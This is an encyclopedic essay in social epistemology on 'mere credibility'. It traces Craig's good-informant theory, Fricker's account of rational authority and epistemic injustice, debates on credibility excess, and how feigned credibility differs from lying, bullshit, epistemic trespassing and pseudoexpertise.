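# Mere credibility: feigned signs of reliability in testimony and expert claims

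## Why we need signs of a good informant

The idea of mere credibility comes from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. A speaker has mere credibility when she shows the signs of a reliable informant but lacks the competence or honesty that her hearers infer from them. For example, a man with no medical training might put on a white coat and give advice about chest pain. The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguished mere credibility from actual reliability in 1998, building on a theory of knowledge that Edward Craig published in 1990. Craig's theory explains why hearers rely on signs.

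Two philosophers named Fricker are important to this subject. Miranda Fricker has written about credibility and the injustice of denying it to people who deserve it. Elizabeth Fricker argues that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing what the speaker says.

### Testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for much more than evidence in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* adopts a broad sense in which a person testifies whenever she tells somebody something, so a stranger's directions and a doctor's diagnosis both count.

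Some definitions of testimony are narrower. C. A. J. Coady held in 1992 that a speaker testifies only if she has the relevant competence, authority or credentials. Peter Graham requires only that she intend her audience to believe she has them, as Nick Leonard explains in the 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Coady's definition is awkward for a study of people who look reliable and are not, because the man in the white coat would not be testifying, and the study would have to leave out how he gets people to believe him. Miranda Fricker identifies testimony with telling, whether or not the teller is competent, so her definition includes him.

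Hardly anyone can check much of what they hear. The 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives Coady's examples. Few people have watched a birth, traced the circulation of the blood or read a fair sample of their country's laws, yet people hold firm beliefs about all these things. People even rely on others to know their own date of birth. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers on both sides of the field's main dispute agree that testimony is perhaps the only way to gain knowledge as broad and deep as people ordinarily think they have.

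Hearers may lack the time or means to check what they are told, and checking tends to lead back to testimony. To find out whether Alice was right, I may have to ask Bill, and to find out whether Bill is a good informant, I may have to ask Carly. Within an ordinary conversation, a hearer can seldom confirm either that the speaker is reliable or that she is sincere. This is true of testimony in general, though anyone who doubts a friend's account of the train times can look them up. A hearer who cannot check can still observe the speaker and the setting.

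### Craig's state of nature

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Craig (1990) observed that every known language seems to have a comfortable equivalent of the verb "to know", which suggests that the word meets some very general human need. To identify that need, he borrowed a device from political philosophy and imagined a "state of nature", a simplified community in which the need would be easy to see. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, describe its members as a small group of language users who talk mostly face to face, cooperate, depend on one another for information, and differ in their skills. For Craig, the state of nature is a type of situation that people still get into every day, rather than a period of prehistory. People are in it, for instance, when they stand at a bus stop in an unfamiliar town and wonder whom to ask.

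Craig starts from the fact that people act on their beliefs about their surroundings. Actions based on false beliefs tend to fail, so people need true ones. They have what Craig called "on-board" sources, their eyes and ears and their powers of reasoning, but these tell them about only a small part of their surroundings. Fred, who is up a tree, can see a tiger that the people on the ground cannot. They have every reason to want Fred's belief as well as their own, because the tiger may be hunting one of them and not Fred, as Craig remarks in a passage that Santos (2018) quotes in *Genealogia epistêmica e normas de credibilidade*.

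People who draw on each other's beliefs also need to tell good informants from bad ones. Mabel, who is in the cave, may also have an opinion about where the tiger is, but it is worth less than Fred's. A villager who gives the two opinions equal weight will sometimes run the wrong way. Craig hypothesizes that the concept of knowledge grew out of a concept that people used to distinguish good informants from bad ones.

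The villager cannot choose between Fred and Mabel by checking which of them is right, because if she could, she would already know where the tiger was and would not need an informant. Bernard Williams had earlier contrasted an examiner, who has the answer and wants to find out whether the candidate has it too, with an inquirer, who lacks the answer and wants it. Craig's villager is an inquirer. She needs some feature of the informant, such as being up a tree, that she can detect without knowing where the tiger is and that correlates closely with being right about it. Craig called this "property X", and it is now usually called an indicator property. Cassidy-Brinn (2011), in *Epistemic Authority in Context*, distinguishes the inquirer's goal, a true belief, from her strategy, which is to look for the property.

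Craig deliberately left open what the property might be. Any feature will do if the inquirer can detect it and it correlates closely enough with being right. How close the correlation must be depends on her situation. Someone in a great hurry may settle for an informant who is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while someone for whom a mistake would be a disaster will want a much closer correlation.

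Philosophers dispute whether all this explains the concept of knowledge. Some think we call someone a knower mainly to signal that inquiry can stop. Kusch and McKenna answer that the concept may well have more than one function, and that nobody has yet produced a rival account as detailed as Craig's. The dispute matters little for the study of credibility, because a person who has to act on what others tell her needs a way of choosing between them, whatever the word "know" is for.

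### Three features

Fricker, in *Group Testimony?* (2012), reduces Craig's good informant to three features. The first is competence. Fred, the informant, believes that a tiger is coming when one is, and would not believe it if there were none. A man who shouts "tiger" every morning fails the second half of that condition, so he is not competent, even though he is right on the morning a tiger comes. The second feature is trustworthiness: Fred is open, willing to share what he believes, and has a good record of not deceiving people. The third is that he has indicator properties by which the person asking can recognise the other two.

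People can know things and still not be good informants. Craig's examples, as Cassidy-Brinn reports them, are a milkman who studies in secret and a little girl who usually lies but is now telling the truth. Santos adds a version of Fred who sits in his tree with a perfect view, though nobody in the village knows he is there. The girl lacks trustworthiness. Hidden Fred has competence and presumably trustworthiness, a combination Miranda Fricker calls rational authority, and lacks only the sign. Mere credibility is the opposite problem, at least for the hearer, because the speaker shows the sign but lacks rational authority.

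Craig's third feature is a property X that correlates with being right about the question, and Fricker's version must also let the inquirer recognise trustworthiness. The tree example shows why someone might want this addition. Fred's being up the tree is excellent evidence that he can see the tiger, but no evidence that he will tell the truth about it. He might lie, for example, if he wanted everyone else to leave the berry bushes. In a village where everyone cooperates, this problem hardly arises, and a sign of good eyesight or a good vantage point is enough. Where interests conflict, the inquirer also needs a sign that Fred is trustworthy.

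Craig and Fricker are closer than they may look. On Kusch and McKenna's reading, Craig already listed honesty among what inquirers want in an informant, and his indicator properties could correlate with *telling* the truth as well as with believing it. A defender of Craig can therefore say that one good correlation covers both. Fricker's formulation adds a reminder that inquirers can be wrong about whether an informant believes the truth and about whether she tells it, and that a sign of one may be worthless as a sign of the other.

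Fricker has a further reason for treating honesty separately, which comes from Craig's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. If a friend comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, I can learn from his nose that the afternoon was sunny. He has told me nothing, so the question of his honesty does not come up. Fricker develops the contrast with Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant overslept, they would be late and perhaps annoyed, but he would not have let them down. If a neighbour asks him the time, however, he might read it off a watch he knows to be unreliable without saying so, or give the wrong time for fun. Either way, the neighbour has a complaint against him that she could never have against a clock, because she trusted him to answer with care and in good faith. Asking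 a question therefore carries a risk that merely observing does not, and the person asking needs signs that bear on that risk.

### Recommendation

In Craig's state of nature, each inquirer wants an informant for herself, here and now. The search for informants then gradually becomes less tied to the inquirer's own immediate situation, a process Craig called objectivisation. Recommendation is the part of this process that matters most for credibility.

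People begin to recommend informants to one another. A recommendation helps only if the informant is good enough for the person who receives it as well as the person who gives it, and the giver often doesn't know how much will depend on the answer. It is therefore safe for her to recommend only people who are very likely to be right. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, quotes Craig's explanation that if we set the standard high, "we need not fear reproach" from those who follow our advice.

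Inquirers then start to treat being recommended as an indicator property in its own right. A villager who has never seen the tree, and could not judge the view from it if she had, accepts Fred because her neighbour vouches for him. As Kusch and McKenna observe, people will now call someone a good informant even when they can see none of the original, natural signs. I gain a lot from this, because I can use informants I would never have picked out myself, just as a patient who knows no medicine can find a surgeon. References, licences and degrees are all recommendations of this kind.

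Jonathan Dancy objected that the person who recommends an informant to me may be worse at detecting good informants than I am, and that I will not find out if I no longer look for the signs myself. MacBain replies on Craig's behalf that to recommend someone is to certify that he meets a standard high enough for anybody's needs, so weak detectors should not trouble us. This does not seem to answer Dancy, because it describes what a recommender undertakes to do, and he asked whether she is able to do it. A recommendation is itself testimony, about Fred rather than the tiger, and the hearer needs the recommender to be competent and trustworthy on that subject. The hearer may have good grounds for thinking that she is, but has still exchanged one judgement about a speaker for another, and a person who wants to pass for an expert now has a second thing to imitate.

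### Those who know but lack the mark

The philosopher Catherine Elgin raises a different objection to Craig and to Michael Hannon, who defends a version of Craig's theory without the story of origins. Most people who have a good indicator property know the answer, but people who lack the property may know it too. An inquirer who goes by the property will not ask them, and may give them no credit if they speak up unasked.

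This may not harm the inquirer herself. If everyone in a laboratory knows whether muons are leptons, a visitor who asks only white men in lab coats will still get the right answer. Elgin objects first to the injustice done to the people the visitor passes over. Her main example is confidence, which Craig offered as a generally useful mark. A girl who has heard for years that girls are bad at mathematics may hesitate over the kind of problem she regularly solves, and listeners may admire assertiveness in a white man but call it pushy in a woman.

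Relying on a poor sign of reliability can also harm the inquirers. In the seventeenth century the Royal Society in London admitted only gentlemen, because it assumed that a man of independent means had no motive to lie. It treated rank as a sign of honesty, but rank had no particular bearing on competence. The Society cut itself off from instrument makers, navigators and apothecaries who knew a great deal about what it was investigating. Its members also took one another's word for their results, so they had little incentive to repeat each other's experiments.

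Craig has a partial answer to Elgin's objection. On some readings, the concept of knowledge no longer requires a detectable sign once it is fully developed, so the instrument maker knows whether or not any gentleman notices. Elgin accepts that her objection would then not apply to the concept of knowledge. It would still apply to how people choose whom to ask.

She proposes that inquirers look for better signs than confidence and rank, which are social or behavioural features that happen to go along with being right. She would have them consider whether a person is sincere, takes care over evidence and admits the limits of her competence, and how well she has done on related questions. Inquirers can judge these things without knowing the answer they are after. They can also consider what a person risks by speaking. A nurse who contradicts a physician takes a risk, so she probably believes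 she has strong grounds, even if she speaks hesitantly.

Elgin offers this as an improvement, not a cure, which seems right. It works best among people who have dealt with each other for some time. Fred's neighbours know whether he exaggerates, but a tourist asking him the way still has to judge him by his looks and manner. The Royal Society changed slowly. At first it listened to commoners only when gentlemen vouched for them. Later it accepted their evident skill as enough, and members began to question one another's findings as well.

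## Fricker's definition of mere credibility

In *Rational Authority and Social Power* (1998), a paper in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, Miranda Fricker starts from Craig's good informant and separates what makes an informant reliable from what makes her look reliable. She also names two kinds of mistake. The early Royal Society made both when it ignored instrument makers who knew a great deal and listened to gentlemen whether or not they knew anything.

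A speaker has rational authority if she is competent and trustworthy, whatever anyone thinks of her. She has credibility if she has the features that lead other people to treat her as competent and trustworthy. A good informant has both, and a merely credible speaker has only credibility.

Rational authority and credibility both vary with the question. Being up a tree gives Fred authority about tigers but not about medicine. Credibility also varies with the audience. The man in the white coat would not seem credible in a village where nobody had ever seen a doctor. A person is therefore merely credible only on a particular question and to a particular group of people.

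### Four combinations

Santos explains the mismatches with a community that needs to know which berries are poisonous. His example extends easily to all four combinations.

| | Has credibility | Lacks credibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Has rational authority** | *Good informant*: a forager who can tell the berries apart, answers honestly and has a record that the village knows | *Unrecognised expert*: a woman who used to get the berries wrong and has recently learned to tell them apart, but whom nobody asks |
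| **Lacks rational authority** | *Merely credible speaker*: a man who has guessed right most of the time, and whom the village now consults | *Neither*: a newcomer who cannot tell the berries apart and says so |

The neighbours who don't ask the woman are not unreasonable, since her record is bad and they cannot know that she has improved. Fricker (2007) describes a similar case in *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of *Epistemic Injustice*. A philosopher looks up an academic on the web, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he attacks a theory in her own field, ethics, she gives his opinion little weight. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker calls the philosopher's mistake an innocent error.

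A speaker can lack rational authority because she is not competent, not trustworthy, or both. The guesser is honest but not competent. The scene from *The Talented Mr Ripley* with which Fricker opens the chapter can illustrate the opposite case, a speaker who is competent but not trustworthy. Herbert Greenleaf's son Dickie has disappeared. Marge, Dickie's fiancée, suspects his friend Tom Ripley of murdering him, but Greenleaf tells her that there is female intuition and then there are facts. Ripley did murder Dickie and knows better than anyone what happened, but he has won Greenleaf's favour and is lying to him. Fricker tells the story to show Greenleaf ignoring Marge, who is right. The story also contains a merely credible speaker, Ripley, and Greenleaf's trust in him makes it easier to ignore her.

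A speaker may have rational authority but be believed for some unrelated reason. Suppose that a seventeenth-century gentleman is an excellent chemist, but his audience believes him only because of his rank. By the definition, he is a good informant, because he has both competence and credibility. Santos reports that Fricker contrasts mere credibility with credibility that comes from the speaker's own relevant dispositions, which might suggest that the chemist is merely credible. But the fault lies in the audience's method, since they would have believed him just as readily if he had known no chemistry.

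### The norm of credibility

The people in Craig's village treat anyone who shows the indicator properties as a good informant. Fricker calls this rule the norm of credibility. On Santos's account, it works there because of a cooperative ethic. The inquirers respect one another and all want the truth about the same things, so they give credibility whenever they see a genuine sign of reliability. Nobody has a reason to fake a sign or pretend not to see one.

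Real communities follow the same rule, but they apply it to whatever features they regard as signs of competence and honesty. Fricker calls these features working indicator properties. Only some of them are good guides, so a community can follow the norm of credibility faithfully and still believe people who are incompetent or dishonest.

Fricker's example comes from the historian Steven Shapin's work on seventeenth-century England. Being a gentleman was the main working indicator property, and people accepted it on every subject. Being a woman, or a man of lower rank, marked a person as a bad informant. Competence differs from subject to subject, so a sign that people accept on every subject can hardly be a reliable sign of competence.

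A speaker who deliberately takes on a working indicator property need not be merely credible. In *An Interview with Miranda Fricker* (2012), Fricker told Dieleman that women's style of speaking carries less authority than men's in many settings. Her example was Margaret Thatcher, who trained herself to speak in a lower voice to have more gravitas in parliamentary debates. A low voice has nothing to do with knowing about inflation or trade unions, but whatever Thatcher knew about them she already knew before the training, and the new voice only removed an obstacle to people's listening.

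Scientists also rely on working indicator properties. Rolin (2002), in *Gender and Trust in Science*, objects to the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when scientists' testimony deserves trust. She argues that he overlooks the possibility that a scientist's credibility is a poor guide to her trustworthiness, and that he gives too little weight to what scientific communities do to guarantee it.

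### Luck, pretence and power

Speakers can gain mere credibility in several ways, and the berry guesser gains it by luck. He is not competent, because he would have called a poisonous bush safe just as readily as a harmless one. Such luck is less rare than it sounds. Suppose a hundred villagers who know nothing about berries each judge ten bushes by tossing a coin. Each has a 56 in 1,024 chance, or about 5.5 per cent, of getting at least eight right, so on average five or six of them will end up with a record that looks like skill. If the village then consults the people with the best records, it may well be consulting guessers. Nobody has lied, the neighbours have reasoned sensibly from what they saw, and the guessers may even believe they are skilled.

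Hearers can also simply be mistaken about what a speaker knows. Fricker imagines an overworked general practitioner whose patients ask him questions that call for a specialist. They have no one else to ask, and they assume he knows the answers. If he tried to correct them, he would damage the confidence that the rest of his work depends on. He knows he is merely credible on these questions, and he would rather not be, because his best advice may mislead his patients about something serious.

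The man in the white coat, by contrast, sets out to look like a doctor. *Feigned credibility* is mere credibility that a speaker deliberately produces by displaying the signs of reliability. According to Santos, Fricker explains that people feign credibility once they have left the state of nature because individuals and institutions that compete can gain by seeming to have rational authority when they don't. They can also gain by making others who have it seem to lack it, for example by discrediting a well-informed critic.

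Fricker is most interested in a further cause, social power, which she describes in the 2007 chapter as a capacity to control what other people do. Particular people may exercise it, or it may work through the structure of a society without anyone in particular exercising it. A traffic warden has power over drivers when she fines them, and also when they park carefully because she might. Fricker uses the term "identity power" for power that depends on shared ideas about what different kinds of people are like, such as the idea that women are intuitive rather than rational. A man may use this power without meaning to, as Greenleaf perhaps does with Marge, and it can work even if neither he nor the woman believes the stereotype.

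Identity power affects credibility because hearers have to judge strangers quickly and use stereotypes to do it. Fricker thinks that hearers are often right to do so, since some stereotypes are accurate, but a prejudiced stereotype will raise or lower the speaker's credibility. Her example is accent. A well-bred accent adds a little credibility, which is sometimes enough to make a hearer accept a claim she would otherwise have left open. It will seldom make anyone believe something absurd, since hearers generally want to believe what is true. A boy from a ruling elite may leave school with such an accent and a confident air, and most people he meets will then give him more credibility than he has earned, even though he isn't pretending and this is how he normally talks.

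In the 1998 paper Fricker generalises the point. She thinks that in societies like ours, the norm of credibility is likely to come under pressure to match the structure of social power. The powerful will then tend to receive mere credibility, and the powerless will tend to be denied credibility that they deserve. She calls the result epistemic injustice, later the title of her book. She supports her claim by explaining how this tendency would arise and by giving historical illustrations. She doesn't measure how strong the tendency is, and we can't use an explanation of this kind to work out how much of a given speaker's credibility comes from power.

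These causes often work together. A swindler with the right accent benefits from pretence and power, and also from luck if his first few predictions come true.

Under Fricker's definition, a speaker is merely credible if she has credibility but lacks rational authority, whatever her intentions. The berry guesser, who deceives nobody, meets this definition. So do the powerful people in the 1998 paper, to whom others give credibility because of their position. If mere credibility required an intention to deceive, Fricker's main example would no longer qualify. One can therefore call a speaker merely credible without accusing her of anything. Showing that she feigned her credibility requires further evidence about why she displayed the signs of reliability.

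### Is rational authority only a form of power?

In the 1998 paper, Fricker argues against two opponents. One is the traditionalist, who thinks that social and political facts have no bearing on the theory of knowledge. She answers that anyone who wants people to have more true beliefs should want to know what stops them from recognising good informants, and that power is one of the things that stop them.

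The other is the reductivist, who holds that reason is just another form of social power. On this view, to say that someone speaks with rational authority is only to say that she has the standing to make others believe her. Fricker connects the view with postmodernism. She told Dieleman that she met ideas of this kind as a student in women's studies. The historical evidence that philosophers had pictured reason as masculine impressed her, but she thought the further claim that reason itself is masculine was "disastrously sexist", because women are rational beings and reason belongs to them as much as to anyone.

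Her argument against the reductivist can be set out like this:

1. A community that depends on informants needs to distinguish people who are likely to tell it the truth from people who are not, and would need to do so even if none of its members had power over the others.
2. So we can say what rational authority is without mentioning power.
3. Rational authority and credibility can come apart: a speaker may have either without the other.
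4. If rational authority were nothing but the power to make others believe one, the two could not come apart.
5. So rational authority is not just a form of social power.

A reductivist may object that no such community has ever existed, since every real village has chiefs and bullies, and that an imaginary village without them proves nothing about ours. But the argument works even if the village is imaginary, because it depends only on the claim that people would have a use for reliable informants whether or not anyone held power. The tiger example makes this claim hard to deny, because the tiger will eat villagers who run the wrong way even if the chief told them to run that way.

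We can describe rational authority without mentioning power, but power still affects who has it. Powerful people can keep others out of schools and laboratories, and so keep them from becoming competent. Fricker's definition of trustworthiness includes a good record of not deceiving people, and someone whom nobody asks has little chance to build one. Being believed too much can also do damage. Fricker suggests that the boy from the ruling elite may become so closed-minded and dogmatic that he can no longer learn from criticism. None of this helps the reductivist much, because power can affect who has rational authority without rational authority being a kind of power.

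To show that speakers can have authority without credibility, or credibility without authority, Fricker needs real cases in which one speaker was in a position to know and another only seemed to be. It isn't enough that we understand the difference. People in the seventeenth century understood the difference between being a witch and passing for one, yet there were no witches. A sceptic could likewise grant that we have a concept of rational authority distinct from credibility, but deny that anybody has such authority. Real cases are easy to find, however. Some people can tell poisonous berries from safe ones, and neighbours who trust someone who can't will eventually get ill.

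The remaining claim is that if authority were only the power to make others believe one, a speaker could not have credibility without authority. The reductivist might reply that the mismatch is only a difference between two audiences. When we say that the berry guesser never had any authority, perhaps we mean only that a later and larger audience believes someone else. But the natural explanation for the later audience's change of mind is that people ate the berries and fell ill, and the reductivist cannot accept this explanation without admitting that some speakers were right about the berries and others wrong. He would also have to say that a lie that everyone believes forever is as authoritative as the truth. His position is stronger on questions that nothing like illness will settle, such as which novels are great, because a change of opinion on these may be only a change in who has influence.

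The reductivist might also identify rational authority with power in general, rather than with the power to be believed. A mismatch would then be possible, since a powerful official may have a reputation for lying. To answer this version, Fricker needs an example of someone with rational authority but no power, and her 2007 chapter has one. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in the 1930s, Tom Robinson, a Black man, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely think him guilty, because prejudice has distorted their judgement of him as a speaker. Robinson has almost no power in that courtroom, but he knows what happened in the Ewells' house and is telling the truth about it, so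 he has a rational authority that the reductivist cannot account for.

That seems to me the most damaging point, because many people are drawn to reductivism by anger at trials like Robinson's.

They want to say that the jury believed the wrong people. But if authority is only power, they can say only that one side had more power than the other, and the jurors would happily have agreed with that.

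### Too much credibility

In the 2007 book Fricker concentrates on people who receive too little credibility, but she also discusses credibility excess, in which a hearer gives a speaker more credibility than the evidence supports. Fricker thinks the hearer has an obvious duty to match the credibility she gives a speaker "to the evidence that he is offering the truth".

Mere credibility is easy to confuse with credibility excess, but it depends on what the speaker is actually like, whereas an excess depends on the hearer's evidence. The villagers who consult the berry guesser give him the credit his record supports, so he receives no excess, but he is still merely credible. A brilliant surgeon whose patients think she never makes mistakes receives an excess, but she is not merely credible, because she is competent and honest.

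Fricker argues that an excess of credibility does not usually wrong the person who receives it. It can be inconvenient, as when the general practitioner carries a burden he doesn't want, or when a professor asks an admiring junior colleague for criticism and gets too little to repair her paper before a conference. But it does not insult them, since their hearers think too highly of them as knowers. Fricker makes an exception for the boy from the ruling elite, whom years of deference may turn into a fool. Even then, she thinks the wrong is cumulative and no single moment of deference is an injustice. She also denies that credibility is a good to be shared out fairly, like wealth or health care. Those goods are scarce and people compete for them, but credibility is generally not finite.

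All of this concerns the speaker who receives the excess, and leaves out the people who act on what he says and those whom nobody hears because he is talking. In 2011 the philosopher José Medina replied that if we find no harm in a single moment of excess, that shows only how short-sighted it is to study single moments. He proposed a proportional view, which judges a person's credibility by comparison with what others get. Robinson's trial supports him, since the jury could not believe Robinson without disbelieving his accusers. Fricker herself calls the trial a "zero-sum contest", which fits awkwardly with her view that credibility is not scarce, though she claims this only in general.

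Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, goes further than Medina and argues that excess credibility can do wrong in a single exchange. In her main example, a group of male scientists judge their female colleagues to be very reliable, exactly as the evidence shows. But the men also assume, with no evidence, that they themselves are even more reliable, so they never accept anything the women report. The men wrong the women despite giving them the credibility the evidence supports, as Fricker requires. Luzzi, in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, likewise argues that a hearer can treat a speaker unjustly while giving her exactly the credibility she merits.

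A defender of Fricker could reply that the men do ignore evidence about themselves. This seems right, and Lackey herself says that beliefs like theirs don't fit the evidence. Her example therefore shows that a hearer who applies the standard of evidence only to the speaker can still treat her unjustly, not that the standard is wrong, because whom he believes also depends on what he thinks of himself and everyone else in the room.

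Lackey makes the same point about other people in further cases. A man may judge a woman's credibility correctly but overrate that of all her male colleagues. He will then side with them when they disagree with her, and give them the opportunities. Credibility is also scarcer than Fricker allows. If two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, one of them has probably made an innocent mistake, and both can remain credible. But if a woman says that an acquaintance raped her during their only sexual encounter, and he says that they had consensual sex on several occasions, one of them is almost certainly lying, so believing either means disbelieving the other.

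A credibility excess can insult the person who receives it. Someone who assumes that a Black man must know a lot about drugs because he is Black gives him more credibility than the evidence supports, and the man has good reason to be offended even before the effects accumulate. This is a counterexample to Fricker's claim that an excess does not insult the speaker as a knower.

Courts can give too much credibility to experts. Lackey takes her example from the legal scholar Deborah Tuerkheimer's book on shaken baby syndrome. In the 1990s doctors testified that if a baby had bleeding beneath the outer membranes around the brain, bleeding in the retina and swelling of the brain, someone must have shaken it. They also said the baby would have lost consciousness immediately, so the culprit had to be whoever was with it at the time. In 1996 a jury convicted Audrey Edmunds, a carer and mother of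 young children, of reckless homicide on such testimony alone, and the court sentenced her to eighteen years in prison. According to Tuerkheimer, research from 2001 onwards showed that infections and other illnesses could produce the same symptoms, and that a baby might stay conscious for hours or days after an injury.

If that is correct, the doctors were merely credible about what the symptoms proved. They presumably believed what they said, and they had real medical degrees. Lackey objects to how the courts used their testimony. One expert would outweigh a defendant's years of caring for children without incident and any number of character witnesses. Lackey thinks that the same testimony from an equally reliable person without the title would almost certainly have led to different verdicts. This conjecture is hard to test, because a jury's main reason for thinking a witness reliable about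 brain injuries is usually that she is an expert on them.

Lackey also objects to matching credibility to the evidence one has, because a hearer may have the wrong evidence through her own fault. In her example, her daughter is supposed to bring the cat in at night but is too busy texting to check, and believes that the cat is indoors. The daughter has no evidence that it is outside, but she should have had some, so her belief is not justified. A bigot who follows only news sources that agree with him is in a similar position, as is an investor who reads only a fraudster's admirers. Everything the investor has read supports trusting the fraudster, but she is still to blame for trusting him if she could easily have read something else.

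Lackey proposes replacing Fricker's rule with the Wide Norm of Credibility, which also covers the hearer's opinion of herself and of the other people involved, as well as the evidence she ought to have. As Lackey (2017) reports in *Norms of Credibility*, Ishani Maitra holds that hearers owe speakers a fair assessment only within special relationships, such as that between a juror and a defendant. Maitra imagines a reader, Zara, who deletes an article as soon as its author says he supports the Tea Party, a conservative American movement about which Zara knows little. Maitra thinks Zara does the author no wrong. Lackey answers that someone who ignores a Black stranger out of racism clearly does wrong the stranger, though they have no relationship.

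Lackey's two papers do not fit together easily. In 2017 she wanted to clear the way for a single epistemic norm covering beliefs about both people and coffee cups. In 2018 she concluded that the norms differ, because justice requires us to compare people with one another and nobody can be unjust to a coffee cup. She says this requirement is epistemic as well as moral, so we cannot reconcile the papers by treating it as only moral.

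Even a hearer who satisfies the Wide Norm may rely on a merely credible speaker. The villagers may know the berry guesser's whole record, compare it fairly with everyone else's and their own, and overlook nothing they could reasonably have found out. They will still ask him about the berries, because his record so far looks just like the forager's.

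## How feigned credibility differs from lying, error and bluff

The berry guesser and the man in the white coat are both merely credible, but only the man in the coat is pretending. A speaker feigns credibility on a question, before a particular audience, if she meets three conditions:

1. *Lack*: she lacks competence or trustworthiness on the question.
2. *Display*: she displays something that the audience treats as a sign of what she lacks.
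3. *Pretence*: she displays it in order to be believed, without believing that she has what it indicates.

If the audience sees through her, she has tried to feign credibility and failed.

The display condition requires the sign to suggest the very quality the speaker lacks. Suppose a skilled doctor recommends a drug because its maker pays him, and hangs his genuine diploma behind his desk. Patients infer from the diploma that he knows medicine, which he does, so he isn't feigning competence. He starts to feign honesty when he tells them he takes no money from drug companies.

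The pretence condition is needed because honest doctors also hang up their diplomas so that patients will believe them, and honest doctors are sometimes wrong. A doctor who misjudges a case displays a sign of competence that she lacks on that question, but she thinks she knows the answer. The condition doesn't require an impostor to think he is incompetent, since some impostors never consider whether their advice is good.

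### Lying

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt points out in *On bullshit* (1988) that someone who lies about how much money is in his pocket deceives his victim about both the amount and what he believes. Someone who feigns credibility deceives people about whether she would know the answer, or whether she would give it honestly if she did.

A speaker can feign credibility without lying about the matter itself. A man who wears a white coat to pass as a doctor may say that chest pain is sometimes serious, which is true and he believes it. People can also lie without showing any sign of reliability, for example by deliberately ticking the wrong box on an anonymous form.

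Lying often involves feigned credibility, but the two are distinct. Nearly every liar keeps a straight face, which is a sign of honesty, and liars who control their manner do feign honesty, as Ripley does with Greenleaf. But they need not feign competence. Frankfurt observes that a liar must think he knows the truth, because otherwise he could not set out to say something false. The man in the white coat can feign competence without having any opinion about what causes chest pain.

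### Bullshit and bluff

Frankfurt calls speech bullshit when the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. A liar pays attention to the facts so that he can mislead people about them, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, and some of it may be true. The bullshitter hides only that he isn't trying to get things right.

Frankfurt thinks bullshitting is closer to bluffing than to lying, because bluffing involves fakery rather than falsity. A counterfeit may be an exact copy, but it is still fake because of how it was made. He quotes a line by Ezra Pound in which a speaker tells someone to name the books of the Bible and not to bullshit him. This is a good way to call a bluff if the questioner knows the books, but one who doesn't might accept any confident list.

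Feigned credibility is a bluff about oneself as an informant. It often leads to bullshit, because a man who poses as a doctor has to say something when people describe their symptoms. Frankfurt notes that people bullshit whenever they have to speak about more than they know. Fricker's overworked general practitioner is under the same pressure. If he answers a specialist question with whatever sounds reassuring, he is bullshitting, though he has not posed as a specialist. Ripley, however, feigns honesty but does not bullshit, because he keeps track of the truth about Dickie in order to conceal it.

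Frankfurt also describes a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator doesn't much care what his audience believes about American history, but he wants them to see him as a patriot with deep feelings. He may be displaying signs of qualities he lacks, but he does it to be admired. He would be feigning credibility if he used the same manner to make voters believe his account of what caused a war when he had never looked into it.

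The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Frankfurt had made too much of the speaker's motives, because honest and conscientious people can also produce writing that nobody could make clear. According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen had not said what counts as clear. A similar objection applies to the pretence condition, since a patient with chest pain is in the same danger whether her adviser is a fraud or honestly incompetent. But an adviser's motives still matter because they affect what he will do next. If the villagers stop relying on track records and start asking would-be foragers to describe the leaves of each bush, a fraud who makes his living from berries will learn the leaves to pass the new test, which the honest guesser will probably fail.

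### Experts outside their field

Some speakers have real expertise, but not on the question at hand. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) counts people as experts in a field only if they have enough evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Epistemic trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not.

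Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers tested this and found no such benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. The public could easily take his prizes as a sign that he knew about medicine, so he plausibly met the lack and display conditions. But the way he fought suggests that he believed what he said, in which case he was in error and was not feigning credibility. The makers of vitamin C tablets, who financed his campaign, may not have shared his belief. A company that advertised Pauling's prizes while doubting that they had any bearing on colds would be feigning credibility, even if Pauling himself was sincere.

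Trespassers may not notice that they have left their own field. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. The question of what killed the dinosaurs, for example, draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist may answer it from geological evidence alone, unaware of how much she is missing.

Speakers who cross into another field do not always lack competence there. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, though they must also know whom to defer to and how. For example, a statistician may be fully competent to identify a miscalculation in a medical trial but unqualified to recommend a treatment.

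### Pseudo-experts

For about thirty years the French media treated Stéphane Bourgoin as a leading authority on serial killers. He said that the FBI had trained him, that he had interviewed 77 killers, and that his interest began after his wife's murder in California in 1976. An investigation found that he had invented the training, the 77 interviews and the murdered wife, and he eventually confessed.

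Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues (2021) use his case to define a pseudoexpert in *Pseudoexpertise*. A pseudoexpert wants non-experts to grant him the status of an expert in some domain, and he does what such experts do for the public, such as answering questions and giving advice. But he either lacks the knowledge and skill to do this properly or is unwilling to follow the norms of the role, which include fairly describing what specialists agree on. The domain must also contain real experts who do, or would do, the job better.

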